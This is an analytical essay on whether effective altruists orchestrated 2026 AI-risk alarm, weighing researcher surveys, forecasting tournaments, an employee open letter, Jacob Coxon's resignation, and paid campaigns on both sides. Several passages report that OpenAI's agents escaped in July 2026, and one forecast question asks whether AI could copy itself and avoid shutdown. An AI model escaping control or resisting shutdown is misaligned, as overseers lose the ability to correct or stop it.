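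About 51 percent of respondents gave a 10 percent chance or more. The figure for everyone invited would be about 28 percent if non-respondents were half as likely to give such an estimate, and about 10 percent if they were a tenth as likely. The survey is therefore decent evidence that thousands of AI researchers worldwide share the worry, but much weaker evidence that half of the profession does.

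People who choose to take part can have unusual views. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, organisers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question, and the mean answer was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap to who chose to come. Selection can also work the other way. AI Impacts thinks its surveys underrepresent researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that people who choose the field may be too optimistic about what it can achieve.

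Thomas Dietterich, another AI researcher, told Scientific American that he doubts most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. Their answers about automation support his doubt. In the 2024 survey, they gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but that every occupation would be automated only by 2098. Since an occupation consists of tasks, it is hard to see why the second would take 56 years longer. If answers depend this much on phrasing, a 10 percent chance of extinction may mean little more than that respondents think it unlikely but wouldn't rule it out.

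News reports often cite these surveys alongside others that measure something else. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But they counted a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than extinction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security professionals it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of American leadership. These professionals are outsiders, but the Future of Life Institute supported the survey.

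### Where the outsiders got the idea

Researchers without EA ties may still have got their worry about extinction from EA. AI Impacts is part of the community, since Clarke and colleagues counted it among the leading safety organisations. Its survey also introduces the idea of extinction to respondents who hadn't considered it.

The idea is older than the movement, though. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* traces it to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about machines that design better machines and added the condition that people must be able to keep them under control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave a 1993 talk subtitled "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era". Both did this before the movement existed, so they couldn't have been deferring to it, though they influenced the people who later wrote for it.

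The best-known converts are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had also come to suspect that digital systems learn better than brains do, because thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and share it instantly. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, he has since told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone, possibly within a decade, doesn't seem unreasonable to him.

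Bengio says he changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT's release, when he concluded that AI might match people within years rather than decades. In 2023 he put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. He has said that he had known the arguments about losing control of AI for years without taking them seriously enough. The community's writing may have given him the argument, but it took the release of ChatGPT to make him act on it. Both men describe reacting to the speed of progress, which they could judge better than almost anyone. These are their own recollections, and like Karnofsky's they can't rule out influences that went unnoticed. Yann LeCun, who shared that Turing Award with them, saw the same progress and still thinks the fear is misplaced.

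Prominent converts also make later surveys harder to interpret. AI Impacts asked its questions in December 2024, two months after Hinton won a Nobel Prize, and some respondents may have been deferring to him.

Surveys by AI Impacts are fairly good evidence that EA's grants did little to change the typical researcher's view of AI risk. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers how likely it is that the long-run effect of human-level AI will be "extremely bad", with extinction as the example. The median answer was 5 percent in 2016, when Open Philanthropy was only starting to fund the field, and 5 percent again in 2023, after several hundred million dollars in grants. The respondents weren't the same people, since the profession grew enormously in between, but the median should still have risen if the grants had changed the typical researcher's mind.

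Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to seek power. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such concepts. A defender of EA would say that the sceptics haven't heard the case, while a critic would say that people don't learn the jargon of a theory they find silly. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it questioned each person only once.

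Some sceptics clearly know the case for catastrophic AI risk. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*) that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that predictions of doom aren't. Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, objected to the scenario in which AI creates a lethal virus. He said that designing one on a computer is not enough, because the laboratory steps must be done in the right order and at the right temperature, and if one goes wrong the whole process fails.

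Researchers elsewhere are just as divided. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the highest answers, between 60 and 80 percent, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg. Others called the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to give a number. Any average leaves out this third group, although refusing to estimate may be a considered position. The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were also divided over a central step in the argument, whether self-improving systems would set off runaway progress.

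### Eight weeks of argument

Professional forecasters have no stake in AI and often have good records in other fields. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions and has received money from Open Philanthropy, ran a tournament in 2022. Specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the estimates ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 percent at the 95th. The median member of the institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks experts for forecasts repeatedly, expects AI to matter by 2040 about as much as a "technology of the century", but expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Outsiders can evidently expect AI to transform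 society without sharing the community's fears.

In 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement. Eleven participants, all specialists, were concerned about AI, and eleven, mostly superforecasters, were sceptics. For eight weeks they read and discussed each other's arguments. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

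Over eight weeks of argument, the concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's median odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. To reach the concerned group's starting point, a typical sceptic would have had to double her odds about eight times, but the sceptics' median odds rose by only about a fifth.

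Different expectations about the next few years explain little of the disagreement between the two groups. One of the questions whose answer was expected to narrow the gap most was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned a 40 percent chance, that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a collapse in population or very low well-being. The sceptics mainly doubted that powerful AI could arrive and overwhelm everyone within this century. The institute traced much of the remaining gap to general assumptions about how the world works, such as how fast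 technology changes society and how far to trust a theoretical argument about something that has never happened.

This is awkward for defenders who say the argument persuades people who give it a fair hearing, because the sceptics gave it one and barely changed their minds. It is about as awkward for critics who say believers have only heard one side, because the concerned listened to able opponents for just as long and still put the risk at one in five. If people's general assumptions decide whether they find the argument convincing, a community devoted to AI risk will fill up with people who share those assumptions, even if none of them ever deferred to a friend or worried about a grant.

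All of this happened before OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, an event that resembles the kind the participants were considering. The same 22 people could say whether it changed their minds. Their forecasts imply that most of the gap should remain.

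## What the campaigns of 2026 show about coordination

OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape on July 21, and by mid-September the heads of several rival AI companies were calling for slower development. In between, AI company employees published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Critics say that effective altruists orchestrated both events. Both left dated records, so anyone can check who acted first and who helped.

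### The employees' letter

The letter appeared on July 28. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI does the research that produces better AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause".

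Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, openly helped to organise the letter. It credited them with organisational support, and news reports such as WDEZ's named them. The day after publication, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

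An appeal to Washington for a way to slow AI had 1,134 signatures on its first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved that evening, includes 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta, along with 18 people who worked elsewhere. In total, 267 people signed anonymously. About 47 percent of the signatories worked at Anthropic, the company with the closest personal links to EA, and a small majority worked at companies where those links are weaker.

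The signatories were a small share of each company's staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the number of employees each company has on LinkedIn. He got 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google and its DeepMind division. Anthropic's figure suggests that the company did not order its staff to sign, since an order would presumably have produced a larger share. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders signed, which makes it easier for a junior employee to sign and a little more awkward to refuse. The letter is therefore good evidence that many senior people were worried, and weaker evidence of what their subordinates would have said unprompted.

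The letter's wording also limits what the signatures can show. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter was "softpedaling". He thought the public could take "address emerging risks" to mean hacking incidents, when many signers meant the end of humanity, and he wanted the letter to mention an option to stop. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous, but defended it because he thought the word "stop" would have driven away many signers. If he is right, some signers would have refused to endorse MIRI's view of the danger. Someone trying to make everyone repeat one doctrine would probably not have chosen wording vague enough for people who reject it to sign.

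The letter was coordinated in the ordinary sense, since it had organisers, a negotiated text and a launch date. But the best-documented outside influence on its wording came from OpenAI, which is unlikely to be a front for effective altruism.

### Coxon's resignation, hour by hour

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, was one of the Anthropic employees who signed in July. Six weeks later he resigned and wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Most of the exact times below come from *Follow the Power*, a hostile commentary by Amuse on X, and are in US Eastern time.

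- **September 8, 7:46 p.m.** The Wall Street Journal publishes an exclusive story about the resignation.
- **8:04 p.m.** Coxon posts his thread. According to The Stanford Review, his account is less than a week old and has no followers.
- **By about 8:19 p.m.** Three advocates have reposted it: Wildeford, Nathan Calvin, who is general counsel of Encode AI, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.
- **About 8:31 p.m.** A program officer at Coefficient Giving becomes the fourteenth person to repost it.
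- **9:27 p.m.** Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorses the warning.
- **September 9.** Bret Baier of Fox News asks Coxon whether he worked with third parties, and Coxon answers, "Not at all." The thread passes 115 million views.
- **September 12.** Amodei publishes his call for a slower pace.
- **September 24.** Pirate Wires reports that a communications firm was working with Coxon.

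In a Wall Street Journal profile, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon said he had decided on his own to leave the industry, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. They quickly amplified what he wrote, and the size of the response surprised him. He rejects the word "whistleblower" because he thinks he only said in public what AI researchers say in private.

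The Journal published its interview about the resignation 18 minutes before the resignation became public, so somebody must have told the newspaper in advance. Critics treat this as the clearest sign of a plan, and it does show that the announcement wasn't spontaneous. But people with news to announce often give one outlet an exclusive and agree on a time, which explains the Journal's head start whether Coxon arranged the interview himself or somebody arranged it for him.

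The early reposts also need an explanation, because three busy advocates are unlikely to have noticed a new account by chance. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) reports that Coxon admitted to the Washington Post that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post, but said he did this after posting. A message sent as soon as he posted could have produced reposts within 15 minutes, but so could one sent that morning, and only the chat would show when he sent it.

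Townhall (2026) adds that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022. This does connect him to the field's largest donor, but it was four years before he resigned, and he worked for two AI companies in between. The scholarship would support the idea that money produced his belief if he had been unconcerned about AI before he applied. However, the Journal's profile says he spent his young adulthood among London's rationalists, who had been discussing the danger for years, which makes it more likely that he was already interested.

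It is also unclear what he stood to gain by resigning. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Townhall puts his time there at less than two months, based partly on a photograph from a July conference. On either figure, he left before the six months Anthropic requires for shares to vest. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and his warning could damage its business.

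### The firm and "Not at all"

The communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, is the most serious item on the critics' list. Pirate Wires based its report on two people with direct knowledge of the arrangement and a September 9 email in which the firm tried to book Coxon for an interview. Pirate Wires also reported that DEY. had booked interviews for Soares in advance, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If so, the firm knew roughly when the announcement was coming. Neither Coxon nor DEY. replied to Pirate Wires' requests for comment.

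DEY. represents Eliezer Yudkowsky and works with MIRI, so it has a plausible reason to help. But its client list is weaker evidence of its loyalties than critics suggest. Asianet Newsable reports that Timnit Gebru has also been a client, and she considers the movement around Yudkowsky a danger to the public.

Coxon gave the Washington Post a narrower answer than he gave Baier. He said he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. This may be true, since the email Pirate Wires obtained is dated the day after he posted it. RedState replies that Baier had asked about the whole process of coming forward, and that a firm was booking interviews for Coxon on the day he said "Not at all".

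RedState has the stronger argument here. Coxon may have thought Baier was asking whether somebody had put him up to it, which is what a person accused of being a plant would most want to deny. But he had taken advice from people in AI safety, given a newspaper the story early and asked friends to spread it, so "Not at all" gave viewers a false impression even if DEY. started work only after he posted. He could easily have said that he made the decision alone and that others were helping with the publicity.

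His answer is a reason to be careful with what he says about the campaign. It matters less for his central claim, that people who build AI fear it could kill everyone, because colleagues including Hubinger confirmed that under their own names. Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said he was speaking for himself, not the company.

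David Sacks raised a different objection, which Amuse on X repeats, when he asked what Coxon had actually disclosed. Coxon told WIRED that Anthropic wasn't cutting corners yet. He forecast what competition might force companies to do, but he brought no documents and revealed no hidden incident. The objection is fair, and it is a good reason not to treat the resignation as new evidence about AI, but it doesn't help show who was behind the resignation.

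### How much the early reposts prove

Advocates would probably repost such a thread quickly whether somebody had directed Coxon or he had simply asked for help, so the reposts can't do much to separate these explanations. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that somebody directed Coxon, telling him to resign or what to say, and an 80 percent chance that he acted for himself and had ordinary help with publicity. Suppose also that early reposts by advocates have a probability of 0.9 if he was directed and 0.8 if he only had help. After seeing the reposts, the reader should put the chance of direction at

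(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 0.22

The estimated probability of central direction rises from 20 to 22 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and someone who thinks reposts are much less likely without direction will get a larger increase.

The reposts are strong evidence that Coxon had some help. If three advocates had only a 1 in 100 chance of finding his thread so quickly on their own, their reposts multiply the odds of ordinary help over no help by 80. People who defended Coxon as a lone voice were therefore almost certainly wrong.

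The Journal's story, the interviews and the Coefficient Giving officer's repost aren't independent clues, so the calculation can't simply be repeated for each of them. Once Coxon had told a few sympathetic people what he was going to do, a newspaper, a publicist and several advocates could all be ready on the night. The clues therefore mostly confirm the same fact. Five clues as weak as the one above would raise the 20 percent to about 31 only if they were independent.

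Other kinds of evidence could change the reader's estimate much more, such as a draft of the thread with an organisation's edits, or an email offering Coxon a job if he resigned on a certain date. If investigators had a 30 percent chance of finding such evidence had he been directed, and a 1 percent chance had he not, finding it would raise the reader's estimate that he was directed from 20 percent to 88 percent. Amuse on X, which lists the advocates' grants at length, concedes that no document shows their donor Jaan Tallinn directing a post.

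### Publicity or a change in the public mood

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, is a useful judge because he doesn't want the alarm to succeed. He thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, and he considers the whole episode very bad for AI. He still believes that Coxon was sincere, and he calls what happened "an opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. He suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups about the post in advance and asked them to amplify it, which he describes as normal practice. Kokotajlo happened to appear on Joe Rogan's podcast that day, which made the episode look even more planned than it was. Lambert thinks nobody involved knew how far the post would spread.

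Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but few people outside the industry heard them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why Coxon's warning spread so much further though it wasn't new. The advocates don't explain the difference well, since they presumably wanted the earlier warnings to spread just as much. Lambert compares those warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which OpenAI's runaway agents and a run of mathematical breakthroughs had dried out by September.

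Obsolete, a newsletter by a journalist writing a critical book about the AI industry, goes further and argues that no astroturfing campaign could get 100 million views in a day, or the industry would already have bought itself a better image. This is a decent argument that money alone didn't produce the views, but organisers could still have played a smaller role. A post from an account with no followers needs somebody with followers to share it first, so without Coxon's helpers, the warning that millions saw might have reached nobody.

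The most developed alternative to orchestration is Mowshowitz's preference cascade, in which people speak up once others have gone first. He says the companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, so the most worried employees feel they must resign before speaking. He thinks this also rules out the theory that the alarm is marketing, since a company that wanted to spread the alarm would not discourage its staff from voicing it.

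The July list gives some support to this account. Robert O'Callahan, who Mowshowitz reports later resigned from Google, had also signed the letter. He and Coxon both took a public step that required little sacrifice, then one that required much more. The 267 people who signed anonymously also seem to have held an opinion they were not ready to voice under their own names. But Hubinger and Marks spoke up within a day or two and kept their jobs, and the two companies with the most signatures had endorsed the letter, so the silence can't have been very strict by then. A good test would be to find out how many of the anonymous 267 have since gone public. If fear of speaking first held them back, a fair number should have done so after September 8.

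Public opinion did change quickly. Mowshowitz quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that the importance voters attach to AI rose as much in one week of September as in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, said that at a meeting in Washington with one representative, about six ended up asking him how much time was left.

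A cascade can also involve a publicity campaign, since somebody has to go first, and organisers who know the theory may choose that person and publicise him. One could estimate the organisers' contribution by comparing how often lawmakers and journalists spoke about extinction in August, after the hacking but before Coxon's resignation, with how often they did so in late September, and then checking whether those who changed had been in touch with the advocates. Mowshowitz gives one example that suggests an influence other than Coxon's helpers. Representative Greg Casar had already become worried after reading a book by Yudkowsky, so he was ready to react when the hacking and the resignation came.

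### The Stanford Review's map of ties

The Stanford Review's October investigation covers the letter, the resignation and the reports on OpenAI's agents in between, and concludes that effective altruists used all three for their own purposes. It mainly looks up the people involved and records their links to EA. These links vary in strength. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025, which is a substantial tie. He also spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and has had an EA Forum account since 2015. The article says the Forecasting Research Institute, where he is an adviser, "itself has an EA Forum account".

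Anybody can open an account on the EA Forum, including people who want to argue with effective altruists. If accounts, old talks, student societies, past jobs, donations and shared funders all count as ties, most people in the field will probably have at least one. For example, if a typical professional in AI safety has a 30 percent chance of each of these six, independently, 88 percent will have at least one. The figure will be lower if the same people tend to have several ties. The Review would need to show that people who took part in the campaigns have more ties than colleagues who stayed out or objected. Soares objected to the letter's wording, though he runs the organisation that Yudkowsky founded.

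Some of the links are also very indirect. The case against Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, includes a donation he made in April to a political committee that gets most of its money from a nonprofit, which in turn gets most of its money from Anthropic. In Hedley's case, the article mentions that Longview received $17.9 million from FTX's Future Fund. FTX collapsed in 2022, two years before the period when the article says Hedley was a director at Longview.

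Several of the Review's statements don't hold up well:

- It says that employees of each of America's frontier labs signed the letter. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing.
- It says that the letter called on the government to slow AI development down. The letter asked for the means to do so later.
- It describes Adler's former employer, the Roots of Progress Institute, as the creation of a "fellow effective altruist", Jason Crawford, without saying what makes him one. Crawford is known mainly for championing technological progress.
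- It says that Tallinn founded and now leads both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn did help to found the institute, but the physicist Max Tegmark was its president when it called for a pause in 2023.

The word "premeditated" is a larger problem. Effective altruists didn't cause OpenAI's agents to escape, and the article itself calls the escape "a standalone cybersecurity incident" that they manipulated. Any plan to use it must therefore date from after July 21, which leaves a week for the letter. People who had been worried for years and had contacts in every company could manage that without a prior plot. The article has much better evidence of planning for Coxon, in the Journal's 18 minutes, but an announcement prepared some days ahead falls far short of showing a scheme that runs from July to September.

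The article also omits Altman's statement that OpenAI helped with the letter's wording, which is more direct evidence of influence than any forum account. It does report that Anthropic was the largest contributor to one congressman who introduced a bill on AI safety on July 23 and the second largest to another. Those donations should matter more than the student societies to readers who worry about companies buying the rules they want.

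The Review has found a small, closely connected field. Encode AI helped to organise the letter, and six weeks later its general counsel was among the first to repost Coxon. The investigators at METR and Redwood Research, who gave the public its first independent account of the hacking, share funders with Encode AI. People in a field this small will often turn up at the same events, and a few donors could weaken all of these organisations by withdrawing. The map supports that worry about concentrated influence quite well, but it does not support the charge that anyone on it received an order.

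### Paid campaigners on both sides

Accusations of astroturfing should depend on whether the audience can find out who is paying, whichever side the campaigners are on. Irreplaceable, which pays its organisers $2,000 a week, wants AI paused and put under public control. Protos reports that the group launched on August 28 with veterans of climate campaigns such as the Sunrise Movement, and that it was recruiting students to lead walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October. Each organiser was to support about a dozen campuses, build political partnerships and run a programme for online creators.

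Build American AI is the sister organisation of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections) that opposes candidates who want to regulate AI. In May the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that a marketing agency had offered her money on behalf of Build American AI. According to Obsolete's summary, influencers could get $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans.

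| | Irreplaceable | Build American AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reported pay | $2,000 a week per organiser | $5,000 per video |
| Names its donors | No | No |
| Organisation behind it | Began at the Center for AI Safety | Sister group of Leading the Future |
| How the link became known | An announcement to effective altruists, and The Atlantic | Press reports and a watchdog |
| False identities | None that Protos reports | Journalists link it to two invented personas |

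Irreplaceable does badly on this test. Its privacy page mentions an Education Fund and an Action Fund, but the group does not tell students who are asked to walk out of class who pays the organiser. The day before the launch, someone running an AI safety fellowship told effective altruists that the group had originated at the Center for AI Safety. Protos could not find this on the group's public pages. The same centre had earlier produced Humans First, the campaign aimed at Trump's supporters. These two cases suggest that the centre has a habit of launching campaigns under new names.

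Build American AI does worse, because it reportedly deceived people about more than its donors. Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, connect the group and its super PAC to two accounts on X that began posting about AI on the same day. One is called "Doomers are dumb", and the other is its supposed opponent, "Jonathan Doomer". Obsolete describes a "Jonathan Doomer" post that showed an assault rifle. If the link is real, industry supporters were impersonating a frightened critic to make such critics look violent. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, had also caught Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to smear critics. Leading the Future blamed an outside vendor and said it had ended the arrangement.

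Responsibility for all this is as disputed as it is on the other side. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave Leading the Future $25 million, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped set it up. OpenAI says that Brockman gave the money personally and that the company doesn't direct the group or have insight into its operations. Lehane says he is not involved in its daily decisions. Obsolete reports that in a text message in June, the director of Build American AI called OpenAI a funder, which OpenAI denies.

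If a shared donor proves that Encode AI takes orders, it also proves that Build American AI speaks for OpenAI. OpenAI distinguishes between the company and its president's donations, and anyone who accepts that distinction can't dismiss Encode AI's independence just because of its grants. Many people in Washington no longer make the distinction for OpenAI. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy there, says congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants.
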